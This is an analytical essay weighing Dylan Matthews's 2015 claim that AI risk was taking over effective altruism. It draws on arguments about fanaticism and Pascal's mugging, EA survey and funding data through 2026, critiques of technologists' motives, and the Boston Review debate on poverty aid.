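Thorstad recalculates a published estimate for a $250 billion programme against biological disasters. In the most favourable of the original models, the programme saves a year of life for between 13 cents and $5, compared with about $100 for the best global health charities. If the risk of extinction from all causes is 20 per cent a century, and the programme protects only the present century, the cost rises to between $250 and $1,000. If the risk from all causes is only 1 per cent a century, the cost is $13 to $50, which is again less than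 the charities. A higher risk in the coming centuries therefore weakens the case for the programme, because less future is likely to be left to save, although advocates usually cite high risk as a reason to act. Thorstad also points out that populations can shrink, and that standard forecasts leave a real chance of there being far fewer than a billion people.

The main way around this problem is to suppose that the danger is temporary. If humanity survives the next century or two and then becomes almost perfectly safe, perhaps because it has spread to other planets or learned to control its machines, the expected number of future lives is enormous again. The pseudonymous blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2025), in *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*, argues that nobody can dismiss this possibility, and that even a low probability is enough. If permanent safety has a one in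 a hundred chance, Bostrom's 10^16 lives become 10^14, which is still far more than 40 billion. Thorstad has replied to arguments of this type that the claim is unlikely on its face, that its defenders have offered little evidence for it, and that calling its probability "non-trivial" doesn't supply any. Matthews's complaint about made-up numbers applies better here, because the disputed chance that the future becomes safe affects the result more than anything researchers know about AI.

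### Should anyone follow the multiplication to the end?

If the probabilities were known to be tiny, most people would still refuse to give up a certain good for such a small chance of a huge one. Philosophers call the opposite view fanaticism. It holds that for any certain good and any probability above zero, there is some finite prize so large that having that probability of winning it is better than the certain good.

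Few people defend relying on tiny chances of saving vast numbers, but Wilkinson does in *In defence of fanaticism*. His main example is like one Matthews might use. A donor with $2,000 can either save one person from malaria for certain or fund research into computers made of positronium, an exotic form of matter, which has a minute chance of creating infinitely many blissful lives. Wilkinson's intuition, like nearly everybody's, is to save the person, but he thinks this intuition is wrong because every way of avoiding fanaticism has worse implications.

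One of Wilkinson's arguments starts with a certainty of saving one life. Trading that for, say, a 99 per cent chance of saving vastly more people looks like a good deal, and so does the next trade on the same terms. After about 4,600 such trades, the chance of success is roughly 10^-20. Anyone who wants to stop earlier has to pick a step at which no prize, however large, is worth a 1 per cent cut in the odds. Wiblin had noticed a related problem with ignoring all chances below some threshold. One person might have to turn down a project that a hundred people, each adding the same small chance, ought to undertake together. Wilkinson's later, stranger arguments show that people who reject fanaticism can end up with choices that depend on remote events they cannot affect, including what happened in ancient Egypt.

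He also cites evidence that people are bad at judging small probabilities. In one experiment, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a 1 in 100 chance of a false match as with a 1 in a million chance. This is a reason to distrust the intuition against long shots, but it is at least as good a reason to distrust the person who proposes a long shot and estimates its odds. MacAskill has said that chasing tiny probabilities seems wrong to him, but that every theory that avoids it has some other implication just as hard to accept.

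The paradox was of limited practical use to a donor in 2015. Wilkinson stipulates that the research has a chance of an enormous payoff that the malaria charity lacks, but the dispute about MIRI was over whether its research had any such chance.

### The size of the risk and the difference a donor makes

Since 2015, people who work on AI have given much higher estimates of the danger. In *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager*, Ozy Brennan asked a number of them how likely humanity was to go extinct within a decade. Their answers included 10, 20 and 50 per cent, and occasionally 99. Brennan's own guess was about 1 per cent, but Brennan still found it worrying that people developing a technology thought it might kill everyone on Earth, and doubted that anyone working on batteries or malaria vaccines would say the same of their work. The researcher David Dalrymple has become more hopeful, and in *Alignment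 with Awakening* (2026), an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, his estimate is down to 5 per cent.

These are personal judgments, and people who expect a catastrophe are more likely than others to take a job preventing one. But even the lowest of these figures is roughly the chance of having red hair, a comparison Brennan makes for 1 per cent, and people can take a risk of that size seriously without a theory of fanaticism. In *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research*, the philosopher Richard Chappell argues that confident sceptics must either be sure that the risk is negligible or think it right to ignore a non-negligible risk, and he finds both positions unreasonable.

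However, a high risk does not make a donation useful. Thornley (2026), in *AI safety can be a Pascal's mugging even if p(doom) is high*, illustrates this with another story. God will toss a coin at the end of time and send everyone to heaven or everyone to hell. A stranger in an alley offers to fix the toss in exchange for your wallet. The offer is still a mugging, even though the chance of hell is 50 per cent, because handing over your wallet is very unlikely to change the outcome.

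Thornley thinks that people who work on AI safety pass this test, since almost anybody is within about four introductions of a president or the head of an AI company. That is weak evidence, because almost anybody is equally close to the people who decide on wars and interest rates, and has no noticeable effect on either. Commenters on Thornley's post made better arguments. One pointed out that the debate is often about what a government should do, and a government can plainly do a lot about a 10 per cent risk. Another observed that if thousands of small contributions together noticeably reduce the danger, it would be silly for every contributor to refuse because each share is small.

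In August 2015, a donor could expect to save about 0.3 of a life by spending $1,000 on bed nets, using MacAskill's estimate of $3,400 a life. To match that, counting only the 7 billion or so people then alive, the same $1,000 given to AI safety had to lower the risk of extinction by about one in 25 billion. By 80,000 Hours' estimate, the whole field received around $10 million a year, so a year of its work had to lower the risk by about one in 2.5 million. That is a low bar if the work helps at all, which explains why supporters felt no need to invoke Bostrom's 10^52 future lives. But an effect that small is also far too small to measure, and the calculation holds only if the year's work did more good than harm. If it did slightly more harm, because it drew money and talent into building advanced AI sooner, then a larger risk makes the donation worse.

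## Was AI risk taking over effective altruism?

Matthews wrote that effective altruism was "becoming more and more about" computer science research to prevent an AI apocalypse, and that talk of existential risk had dominated the conference at Google. Scott Alexander disputed both statements in *Figure/Ground Illusions*, the second of his replies. He argued that AI risk had an equal place among effective altruists and almost no place anywhere else, so a visitor mistook its equal place for dominance. He used himself as an example, saying that he gave less than a third of his donations to AI causes and told people who asked that he didn't know whether they should give. But nearly everyone else was sure the answer was no, so he kept having to defend "I don't know" and came across as a partisan.

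He supported this with figures from a survey, the conference programmes and the budgets of the charities.

### The 2014 survey

In *The 2014 Survey of Effective Altruists*, Hurford, Reese and colleagues analysed the answers of 813 people who agreed that they could "however loosely" be described as effective altruists. Of these, 77 had given money to MIRI and 211 to the Against Malaria Foundation. Of the ten causes listed, poverty came first with 579 supporters. AI risk came fifth with 332, other existential risks seventh with 301, and any remaining concerns about the far future last with 233. Alexander reported all of this correctly.

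The ranking understates AI's popularity, though. People could tick as many causes as they liked, and the questionnaire divided worries about the long-term future into three options. Hurford and colleagues combined the three and found that 441 people, or 54 per cent, had ticked at least one, compared with 71 per cent for poverty. One reader, commenting on *The 2014 Survey of Effective Altruists* on the movement's forum, thought the main message was that the big causes were roughly evenly split. The donation figures need a similar adjustment, because many respondents were students who gave nothing. Of the roughly 460 people who reported giving something in 2013, about one in six gave to MIRI and nearly half gave to the malaria charity.

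Alexander said that the survey "massively overestimates" concern about AI, because only the websites interested in AI had publicised it well. He was right that it overestimated concern. The largest group of respondents that the organisers could trace, 288 people, came from LessWrong, a forum that Yudkowsky founded and where many people worried about AI. GiveWell and the Centre for Effective Altruism never circulated the survey. Giving What We Can had 644 members in November 2014, yet only about 80 respondents had given away a tenth of their income, so the survey probably missed many people who gave to poverty charities (although many members were students who had not started giving). But "massively" seems too strong, because existential risk had the support of 40 per cent of respondents from the movement's Facebook group and 34 per cent of those whom the organisers contacted personally, compared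 with 45.5 per cent of those from LessWrong.

The survey's date is a bigger problem. Respondents answered between May and early October 2014 and reported their donations from 2013, before Bostrom's book, the Puerto Rico conference and Musk's gift, the events most likely to have changed people's minds. So the survey is decent evidence that few donors gave to AI work in 2013, but almost no evidence about the year before Matthews's visit.

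### Counting sessions

Alexander found about thirty sessions on the programme at Google, one explicitly about AI and two about existential risk more broadly. Jeff Kaufman's index, *EA Global Videos* (2015), gives the same result. It lists 31 sessions, including the panel with Musk, a talk by Bostrom called "Astronomical Stakes" and a session on how to make a difference in x-risk. But global poverty and animals also had just one dedicated session each. Many of the others were about the movement itself, such as how to run a local chapter or what mistakes effective altruists make with their careers. The programme is better evidence for Matthews's complaint about meta-charity than for either man's view on AI.

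A count like this treats every session as equal. Alexander admitted that the AI panel had special billing, and attributed it to the fame of speakers like Musk. He is probably right about the organisers' motives, but the best-attended hour or so was still about AI. AI also came up in sessions with neutral titles. In one, eight organisations gave updates on their work, and three of the eight were MIRI, the Future of Life Institute and the Future of Humanity Institute.

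Alexander had not been at the conference. Matthews had, and spoke on a panel about the media, but a programme would not show how much people there talked to him about AI. For example, Matthews remembers meeting Buck Shlegeris, then a software engineer at PayPal, who later founded the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, but Kaufman lists Shlegeris only under a session called "Life as an EA".

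Still, Matthews's conversations over one weekend were not a representative sample. People may have talked to him about AI because of the panel, or because his disbelief invited argument. The location matters too, because the San Francisco Bay Area accounted for only 49 of the 590 people who named their city in the 2014 survey, even though that was more than any other place. Alexander found only one item on AI or x-risk on the Melbourne programme, which also had one called "Christianity And Effective Altruism". Staff at the Centre for Effective Altruism also said that people focused on AI were a minority of the movement. Matthews was probably right about what people discussed in Mountain View, but he had much less reason to generalise from that to the whole movement.

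### The money in 2015

Finally, Alexander compared budgets. He estimated that the world gave about $50 billion a year to fight global poverty and less than $5 million to work on AI risk. Telling someone to donate to AI risk work therefore meant, in practice, that it should get more than one ten-thousandth of the combined money.

Alexander's $5 million was probably too low for 2015. GiveWell put the annual budgets of MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute at about $1 million each, excluding Musk's gift, and 80,000 Hours' estimate for the whole field was about twice his. Doubling his figure hardly affects his point that AI risk was neglected. But most of the $50 billion came from people who had never heard of effective altruism, and Matthews was complaining about what effective altruists did with their own money. They could have moved their entire share to AI without visibly changing the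 $50 billion total.

Carl Shulman, a researcher long associated with Bostrom's institute, made a more relevant comparison in the comments on Alexander's post. Open Philanthropy, the movement's largest funder, had added about $1 million to Musk's grant programme, but it was giving tens of millions to the global poor, including $25 million to GiveDirectly the week before. Shulman added that Open Philanthropy ranked biosecurity above AI among the catastrophic risks it might work on, and that Giving What We Can still recommended only poverty charities. The GiveDirectly grant alone was more than twenty times what Open Philanthropy had put into AI risk that summer. Matthews was therefore wrong if by "becoming more and more about" AI he meant that the movement's money was already going there.

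### A takeover is a trend

A commenter called Jiro pointed out that "taking over" describes a process. A small part of a movement can be taking it over if it is growing quickly, and a single year's figures cannot show whether it is. Jiro also thought it mattered whether that part came from outside the movement. If a quarter of doctors believed in homeopathy, many people would say it was taking over medicine, even though a quarter is far from a majority.

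Alexander replied that concern about extinction had been part of effective altruism from the beginning. He said he would bet that AI and x-risk were declining as a share of the movement, because a large part of it had come from LessWrong in 2010 and it had since attracted other people. He admitted that he was relying on impressions, since there had been only one survey. Jiro then asked how the movement had presented itself early on, because if its leaders had played down AI at first and talked about it more later, people would notice the change and call it a takeover. This fits Matthews fairly well, since he had come expecting bed nets and AI was new to him, even if it was familiar to the people in Oxford.

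Another reader, Gudamor, explained why impressions of how a movement's priorities are changing deserve less trust than impressions of what they are at one time. Suppose 20 per cent of a movement cares most about AI in two successive years, and each year's estimate can be off by five points. Someone could then think the share had fallen from 25 to 15 per cent, or risen from 15 to 25, when it hadn't changed. This problem applies to both Alexander's bet and Matthews's alarm.

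Shulman again provides the best evidence from the time about the direction of any shift. He thought any shift consisted of Open Philanthropy "getting a little bit involved in AI", more interest in catastrophic risks around the Centre for Effective Altruism, and perhaps more people at events who cared about AI. He attributed it largely to Bostrom's book and to endorsements from mainstream figures like Bill Gates and Stuart Russell. All of those changes were in the same direction, and judging by the later surveys, Alexander would have lost his bet.

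### What effective altruists said they prioritised

Later surveys asked people to rate causes instead of ticking them, so their percentages cannot be compared with those from 2014, though their rankings roughly can. *EA Survey 2024 Cause Prioritization* (Pedersen and Moss, 2025) traces the ratings back to 2015, when global health and poverty clearly led. Ratings of AI risk have risen steadily since.

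AI risk rose unevenly in the ranking. In 2019, according to *EA Survey 2019 Series Cause Prioritization*, climate change narrowly pushed it from second place to third, and global poverty was still first. The same survey contains the clearest sign that people were changing their minds, since a change in the ranking alone could come from new people joining. In Rethink Priorities' *EAS2019 Cause Prioritization*, 42 per cent of respondents said they had switched their main cause since joining. Of those, 57 per cent had moved away from global poverty and 54 per cent had moved towards the long-term future and catastrophic risks. Nearly a quarter of all respondents, then, had once put poverty first and no longer did.

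Jamie E and Moss (2024) report in *EA Survey* that global poverty and AI risk were the two highest-rated causes by 2022. In 2024 they tied for the highest rating, with about 70 per cent of roughly 1,850 respondents putting each at or near the top. Thirty-five per cent called AI risk a top priority, and 30 per cent said the same of global health and poverty. Since 2022, only the ratings of AI risk and animal welfare have risen.

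Pedersen and Moss also asked how the movement should divide its resources. People who described themselves as highly engaged would give 39 per cent to longtermist causes, which include AI and other catastrophic risks, and 30 per cent to helping people in the near term. Less engaged people would give 30 per cent to longtermist causes and 46 per cent to near-term help. The highly engaged are presumably the ones who go to conferences and work for the movement's organisations, so a visitor to an event would hear more about AI than the average answer suggests. If the same was true in 2015, Matthews and Alexander could both have accurately described what they saw.

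### Where the money went after 2015

In May 2016 Holden Karnofsky announced that Open Philanthropy would make AI risk a major priority for the year, but its spending shifted slowly. Longterm Wiki (2026), which relies on an analysis published on LessWrong, puts Open Philanthropy's spending on AI safety from 2017 to 2024 at about $336 million out of $2.8 billion, or 12 per cent. That may be an underestimate, because Open Philanthropy's successor now reports $168 million for 2024 alone, using a definition that includes AI security and the training of new researchers. Even so, most of the money went to other causes during the years when AI was rising in the surveys.

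The sums then grew very fast. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) gives $351 million for 2025 and reports that the funder is on track to commit over $1 billion to AI safety, security and training in 2026. It committed $352 million in August 2026 alone, slightly more than in all of 2025. Its giving to global health has also grown. On 23 July 2026 it announced $1 billion for GiveWell's recommendations (discussed in the forum post *Coefficient Giving just gave GiveWell $1 billion*, 2026).

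| Year | AI risk | Global health and poverty |
|---|---|---|
| 2015, to August | about $1.2 million | tens of millions, including $25 million to GiveDirectly |
| 2025 | $351 million | about $350 million |
| 2026 | on track for over $1 billion | at least $1 billion |

The 2025 figure for global health is an estimate. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) reports total giving of just over $1 billion, and Moore's *Updates on the effective giving ecosystem 2026* (2026) attributes roughly 35 per cent of that to global health. Over ten years, funding grew about three hundredfold for AI and several times over for global health.

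AI's growing share of the funder's giving is less reassuring for people who care mostly about poverty. AI received at most a few per cent in 2015, about a quarter in 2024 and about a third in 2025. Moore puts all catastrophic risks, including AI, pandemics and other dangers, at half of the 2025 total.

By Moore's rough estimates, about half of the money from more than 70 organisations that raise or direct funds for effective charities went to global health in 2025, and 30 per cent went to catastrophic risks, up from 20 per cent the year before. Without Coefficient Giving, the share for catastrophic risks fell from about 20 per cent to 10, and global health received around 70 per cent. Much of that 70 per cent came from GiveWell, which funds only global health. Still, the recent rise in the share for catastrophic risks seems to have come almost entirely from Coefficient Giving, whose money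 comes mostly from one couple. A few smaller funders focus more on AI. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn finances, gave 86 per cent of its $34 million to AI in 2025, according to *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025).

Year-to-year changes in these data can mislead. *Historical EA funding data* (2025) first concluded that AI was squeezing out global health, but withdrew some of its conclusions after missing grants were added. A commenter calculated from the same spreadsheet that funding fell between 2022 and 2024 by 9 per cent for global health and by 13 per cent for long-term causes. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX, which had been a large source of money for the movement, collapsed in November 2022, reducing the total available.

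Alexander's argument that AI safety is neglected is also weaker now. The estimates in *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) add up to roughly $1.8 billion for AI safety in 2026, including $250 million from OpenAI's foundation. That is about 1/28 of his $50 billion figure for global poverty, up from 1/10,000. AI safety still receives far less money than global poverty, but donors can no longer assume that almost nobody else is funding it.

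### What Matthews got right, and when

In August 2015 Matthews was right that interest in AI was growing, and probably right that it dominated the conversation at the EA Global event at Google. But poverty still had the most support and by far the most money, so his article was premature as a description of the whole movement. By 2024 it would have fairly described what effective altruists said they cared about, if he had added that global health was tied with AI for first place. By 2025 it also fit the largest funder's budget, though not the giving of most other donors in the movement.

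His fear that AI would crowd out the global poor is harder to judge. Spending on their health has gone up, which most people would not expect if AI were crowding them out. But Coefficient Giving acknowledges that it still has to make some zero-sum decisions between its causes, so some of the money for AI would otherwise have bought bed nets or vaccines. A larger budget also doesn't mean that the poor are better off overall. In its 2025 reporting year, GiveWell approved 25 grants, worth $53 million, to meet urgent needs after governments cut their aid, according to its *Metrics Report 2025*. More than half of that money went to preventing malaria.

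## Did technologists favour AI risk because it suited them?

Matthews also tried to explain why effective altruists cared about AI. In Vox he called the movement "very white, very male, and dominated by tech industry workers", and said that the ideas it favoured increasingly reflected its members' "class position and interests". He admitted that he might be overgeneralising, but said that "the computer science majors have convinced each other" that computer science research is the best way to save the world. He seems to have meant both that people may believe something because it makes their own skills important, and that they may miss an objection because everyone they talk to has led a similar life.

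Srinivasan put more weight on vanity. She thought that a method built on guessed probabilities could easily produce "exactly what we want to hear". She named three rich supporters of research on existential risk, Musk, Jaan Tallinn and the PayPal founder Peter Thiel, and asked who wouldn't want to believe that their work had "overwhelming humanitarian significance". She also called effective altruism a rather homogenous movement of "middle-class white men", but in that sentence she was describing their fight against poverty. People of the same background had also chosen bed nets, so background can't be the whole explanation for the focus on AI.

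### When does a motive matter?

If people would hold a belief whether or not it was true, their holding it is no evidence for it. Suppose you think there is a 10 per cent chance that AI safety research is valuable, and then meet a roomful of clever people who are convinced that it is. If such people are three times as likely to be convinced when the claim is true as when it is false, you should raise your estimate to 25 per cent. If you then learn that they would have been convinced either way, because they find the idea flattering, you should return to 10 per cent. You have no reason to go lower, because their motive for believing the claim is not evidence that it is false.

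The motive also doesn't affect evidence that you can check for yourself. A dentist who earns money from crowns has a reason to recommend one, so a patient may want a second opinion, but the dentist's income doesn't change the X-ray. Malaria charities can point to trials of bed nets. In 2015, AI safety had very little evidence of this kind. Much of the case depended on the judgment of people who had thought about the subject for a long time, most of them because they already cared about it. It was therefore fair to ask about their motives, and more important than it would be for bed nets.

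Questioning technologists' motives becomes merely a personal attack when it replaces an argument. Matthews also made other arguments. Srinivasan relied more heavily on motive, because she gave no separate reason to doubt that advanced AI could be dangerous.

### The replies in 2015

Carey complained that critics dismissed people who worried about AI as ignorant if they were not computer scientists and as self-serving if they were. This is a reasonable complaint about the debate as a whole, but it doesn't answer Matthews, who made only the second accusation. The two accusations are also consistent, since a critic can want people who warn about AI to have expertise and nothing to gain from the warning.

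Carey's examples were more useful. Yudkowsky had wanted to build AI before he switched to making it safe. Bostrom came from philosophy. Russell was already a professor of AI when he came to take the danger seriously during a sabbatical. His case is the most persuasive, because a professor gains little by saying that success in his own field might be a disaster. Yudkowsky gave up a plan, but he could believe his work was enormously important both before and after, and Srinivasan distrusted that sort of belief.

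An effective altruist who answered Srinivasan on the movement's forum wrote that everybody around the Centre for Effective Altruism and GiveWell had started with global poverty (or, at GiveWell, with American education as well). Hardly any of them had a background in computer science or technology, and they had come to support AI safety research after several years of engaging with the arguments. It is harder to accuse people of flattering themselves when their training and earlier commitments would not predict their change of mind. But this evidence covers the staff of a few organisations, and Matthews was talking mainly about the people he met at Google. The forum writer also admitted that effective altruists were probably biased in favour of the political status quo.

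A crude version of the charge, that people favoured AI risk out of financial interest, fits the Oxford founders badly. According to Srinivasan, MacAskill had committed to giving away everything he earned above £20,000, and Ord everything above £18,000. Vanity is harder to rule out, because people can give away their money and still enjoy believing that their work matters.

Critics have since disputed the claim that these people began with poverty. Techdirt's *Effective Altruism’s Bait-and-Switch* relies on a dissertation by Mollie Gleiberman, who argues that the movement addressed two audiences from the start. The public and new recruits heard about global poverty, while the core community focused on the ideas of Bostrom and Yudkowsky. Her argument has some support, since people in Oxford did have early ties to Bostrom's institute. It is less convincing as a general account, because the movement's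 largest funder was spending far more on the global poor than on AI in 2015, which would be unlikely if poverty were only a front. Some people probably cared about AI all along while others were converted, and the forum reply is good evidence only about the converts.

Readers of the forum post also objected that none of the three rich backers was an AI researcher, so AI safety did not make their own work more significant. One reader would have expected men like Musk and Thiel to be optimistic about technology, and thought their worry deserved more attention for that reason. Srinivasan had also blurred the difference between AI safety research and AI research in general when she wrote that effective altruists wanted more money spent on computers. These are good points, although a billionaire can feel just as important for funding work meant to save humanity as for doing it.

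In *Trying to Do More Good*, Jeff Kaufman recalls that effective altruists he knew were very worried about AI, while AI researchers he knew from school, including some at Google Brain and DeepMind, thought the concern was science fiction. He spent two months interviewing people to understand why they disagreed. If AI risk appealed to people because it flattered computer scientists, AI researchers should have liked it most. But these researchers also had a motive to reject it, because it implied that their work might kill everyone. Self-interest can therefore explain both belief and disbelief, so it is not much use for deciding who was right.

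### Who the effective altruists were

Matthews was right that the movement was mostly male. In the 2014 survey by Hurford and colleagues, 75 per cent of those who gave their gender were men. The figure was 84.5 per cent among people who reached the survey through LessWrong and about 70 per cent among those the organisers contacted personally. Since the survey probably included too many people from LessWrong, the movement may have been somewhat less than 75 per cent male.

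He was probably right about ethnicity too, although comparable figures begin only in 2017, when 88.5 per cent of respondents were white. By 2024 that share had fallen to 75 per cent. The share of men fell to 69 per cent between 2014 and 2024, with most of the drop before 2018.

"Dominated by tech industry workers" was an exaggeration for the movement as a whole. *2014 Survey of Effective Altruists* summarises a questionnaire by 80,000 Hours in which 16 per cent of people planned to go into academia, 9 per cent each into finance and software engineering, and 8 per cent each into medicine and non-profits. People on a career-advice website are not a perfect sample, and a conference at Google would attract more engineers. But Matthews's remark about computer science majors was closer to the truth. Rethink Priorities' *EAS2018 Community Demographics and Characteristics* reports that computer science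 was the most common subject of study, ahead of mathematics and philosophy. In 2019, software engineering was also the most common field in which respondents had at least three years of work or graduate study, with 27 per cent of the answers.

He had a good case on class. Almost 30 per cent of the people who named a university in the 2024 survey had attended one of the world's top 25. MIT Technology Review's *Inside effective altruism* (2022) similarly charges that people in the movement share a "social, economic, and professional class" and a technocratic worldview.

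In August 2015, staff at the Centre for Effective Altruism conceded that the movement could be more diverse, though they said its members already came from around the world, across the political spectrum and many social backgrounds. The Centre already employed someone full-time to work on inclusivity, and it published a formal position on diversity in 2018. None of this was a concession about AI, and a more diverse movement might still have reached the same conclusions.

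### Did background predict support for AI?

A mostly male movement with many programmers could still have chosen AI for other reasons. If Matthews's explanation is right, effective altruists who fit his description should favour AI more than those who don't.

The evidence from 2015 does little to support him. *The 2015 Survey of Effective Altruists*, which the volunteer group .impact ran that November, found that 37 per cent of respondents called poverty the top priority. Research into which causes matter most came second with 9.4 per cent, so AI must have had less. Few respondents put AI first, even though about 74 per cent were men and a fifth had first heard of effective altruism through LessWrong.

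Later surveys allow a closer comparison:

- In 2020, women and non-binary people gave more support than men to causes that help people in the near term, as Moss reports in *EA Survey 2020*. Among the more engaged respondents, though, men and women did not differ in their support for longtermist causes.
- A later analysis, *EA Survey Cause Prioritization*, found that men, white people and younger people were more likely to put longtermist causes ahead of near-term ones. This held after the researchers adjusted for the other characteristics they had measured.
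- In the 2024 survey, demographic differences were small compared with the effect of engagement in the movement, according to Ballan, in *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?*

There is therefore some support for Matthews, but gender and ethnicity explain only a little. The trend over time is awkward for him too, because the movement became less white and slightly less male during the years in which its ratings of AI risk rose. (Many other things changed in those years, including AI itself.)

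The effect of engagement is harder to interpret. Highly engaged people may rate AI risk higher because they have studied the arguments, or because their friends and colleagues believe in it and people who disagree leave. Matthews meant something close to the second explanation when he said that people had "convinced each other". Ballan also reports that people who accepted longtermism, or who were comfortable with long shots, gave AI a higher priority, and that people who deferred to mainstream experts gave it a lower one. These findings fit either explanation, and surveys taken at one moment can't separate the two. A better test would be to follow new members for several years, record what they read and whom they know, and compare programmers with doctors and philosophers who are equally involved.

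Effective altruists also reached convenient conclusions outside AI. Hurford and colleagues reported that 34 per cent of people who named a career plan in 2014 intended to earn to give. It is very convenient for a trader to learn that spending a trader's salary on bed nets can save more lives than a doctor's career. Anyone who discounts the case for AI safety because it flatters programmers should apply a similar discount here. Unlike with AI safety, however, a sceptic can check the bed-net half of the trader's argument against trials.

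### The charge once there was money in AI

In December 2022, weeks after the collapse of FTX, the AI researcher Timnit Gebru restated the charge in Wired. *Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of ‘AI Safety’* described effective altruism as an "overwhelmingly white male group" with an alarming influence in Silicon Valley. Her main complaint was that the movement was now steering AI research and encouraging a race to build harmful systems in the name of safety. Matthews had worried about what computer scientists told one another at a conference, but by 2022 people who shared those scientists' concerns had helped to found and finance AI companies.

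Anthropic is the clearest example. *Effective altruism movement*, a compilation of Scott Alexander's writing on effective altruism, lists several effective altruists among Anthropic's founders. The company's early investors included Tallinn, Moskovitz and the FTX founder Sam Bankman-Fried. In 2015, a believer in AI risk could hope for a sense of importance and a salary at a small nonprofit. A few years later, a believer could also own shares in a company whose value depended on AI becoming very powerful.

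The money made from language models cannot explain why people believed in AI risk in 2015, because nobody had made it yet. Bostrom and Yudkowsky had already been writing about the danger for years. This is the strongest reply to the newer form of the charge. Another problem for the critics is that companies usually play down the dangers of what they sell. Tobacco companies, for example, did not pay researchers to publicise lung cancer. A critic can answer that calling a product "powerful enough to end the world" also advertises it, and that strict safety rules may keep out smaller competitors. Both are possible, but a company that wanted only to impress investors could talk about curing diseases without mentioning extinction.

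Someone who owns part of an AI company has a financial reason to think that AI will be powerful and that the world is safer if careful people build it first, but no financial reason to think that AI is so dangerous that everyone, however careful, should stop. So outsiders should be most suspicious when an investor or employee argues that the danger is real but their own company should keep building. They could ask what evidence would persuade that person to support a halt, and whether the person has ever backed a rule that would cost the company money.

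## What did the Boston Review forum object to, and did it concern AI?

The forum was about poverty. Peter Singer's closing reply in Boston Review answers all eleven respondents by name and mentions neither AI nor human extinction. The responses by Daron Acemoglu, Angus Deaton and Jennifer Rubenstein don't mention them either. If any of the other eight respondents raised either subject, Singer didn't address it. The closest these four texts come to AI is Acemoglu's remark that many economists consider algorithmic trading socially useless.

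The forum still matters to the dispute about AI because its contributors accused effective altruists of caring only about what they could measure, while Matthews accused them a month later of backing something nobody could measure.

### Singer's essay and a misplaced quotation

Singer opened with Matt Wage, the Wall Street trader, who had taken his ethics class at Princeton in 2009. Singer tells the story at more length in *What Is Effective Altruism?*, the first chapter of his book *The Most Good You Can Do*. Wage calculated that someone giving a tenth of an average income to an effective charity could save about a hundred lives over a career, and compared this to kicking open the door of a burning building and letting a hundred people out. Singer adds that on a trader's pay Wage was on course to save that many within a year or two. That estimate looks high, since $100,000 saves about 30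 people at MacAskill's price of $3,400 a life.

Singer (2015) holds that a minimally acceptable ethical life requires people who live in comfort to devote much of their spare money or time to helping others, and that a fully ethical life means doing the most good one can. His best-known example is "Batkid", a five-year-old with leukaemia whom the Make-A-Wish Foundation turned into a superhero for a day in San Francisco. In *What's not to like about Effective Altruism?*, the journalist Gunther (2015) reprints the passage in which Singer says that an average wish costs $7,500 and that the same money spent on malaria would save at least three children.

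One online collection of quotations makes it look as if the essay also dealt with AI. Under Boston Review's *The logic of effective altruism* (2015), it lists a passage in which Singer observes that the evolution of superior intelligence was bad for chimpanzees but good for humans. He argues that if conscious, intelligent machines replaced our species, that would not in itself be a catastrophe from an impartial point of view, and that what matters is whether the machines would promote the wellbeing of all sentient beings.

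The passage almost certainly comes from the book. The collection's page on *friendly AI* credits it to the magazine but cites page 176, a number far more likely in a book. An older page on the same site credits the same words to page 176 of a book that Singer published in New Haven in 2015, though it misstates the title as *Doing the Most Good*. Singer also writes "as we have seen" about the views of Bostrom and the philosopher Derek Parfit, so he must have discussed them earlier in the same text. The essay and the book are easy to confuse because they share a lot of material and describe Wage and Batkid in nearly the same words.

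So Singer had written about AI risk by July 2015 and apparently left it out of the essay. This fits only loosely with the later accusation that the movement showed newcomers its work on poverty first, since he had discussed AI risk in a book for general readers.

### Charity, governments and evidence

Acemoglu and Deaton, economists who both later won the Nobel prize, thought effective altruists misunderstood why people are poor.

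Acemoglu feared that when foreign charities provide health care, citizens have less reason to trust their government or keep watch over it, and the government gets less practice at running things. He compared this to vigilantes protecting a neighbourhood. Residents may welcome them at first, but vigilantes are biased and nobody controls them, and people start to ask why they should pay for police. He thought relying on charities was especially dangerous in countries like Pakistan, Nigeria and Haiti, where relations between state and citizens are already bad.

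He also doubted that anybody could measure the social value of a donated dollar. Comparing saving a one-year-old's life with sending a six-year-old to school requires a value judgment, however much data there is. Economic growth has lifted far more people out of poverty than aid has, and growth may depend on political institutions. If so, a group like Amnesty International, which pressures bad governments, might do more for the poor than a charity that hands out vaccines, but no experiment could show it.

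Deaton went further, writing that children "are not dying for the lack of a few thousand dollars". He blamed neglected health systems and governments that their own citizens have good reason to distrust. He accused Rwanda's president, Paul Kagame, of "farming" children, by which he meant keeping more of them alive in exchange for foreign support for an oppressive regime. He told his Princeton students to go to Washington or London and oppose the arms trade, as well as tariffs and trade deals that hurt poor countries.

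He argued that if saving lives were so cheap, the world would already be a much better place. This argument is weak because cheap opportunities can last for decades when the people who would benefit have no money and the people with money aren't looking for them. He also pointed out that the World Bank and other official agencies use the same evidence as GiveWell, with far bigger budgets, and have not ended poverty, but that doesn't show that one more bed net protects nobody.

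The political objection is harder to answer. A trial of bed nets compares villages that get nets with villages that don't, and both groups usually live under the same government. If aid makes that government more secure or more negligent, it does so for both groups, so comparing them won't reveal the effect. A trial can therefore show that nets prevent malaria but not whether aid does the political harm that Acemoglu and Deaton had in mind. However, GiveWell directed $28 million in 2014, which is hardly enough to keep a dictator in power, and Acemoglu said his objections would have little force if effective altruists remained a small group.

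Singer and Deaton also disagreed about Deworm the World, a charity that treats children for intestinal parasites and was fourth on GiveWell's list. Deaton said that claims of its effectiveness contradicted a large review by the Cochrane Collaboration, a respected compiler of medical evidence. Singer replied that GiveWell had already explained why the review did not directly challenge its recommendation. Deaton thought deworming most likely works better in some places than others, depending on climate and sanitation. If he was right, an average price per life saved is a poor guide to what a donation will do in a given district.

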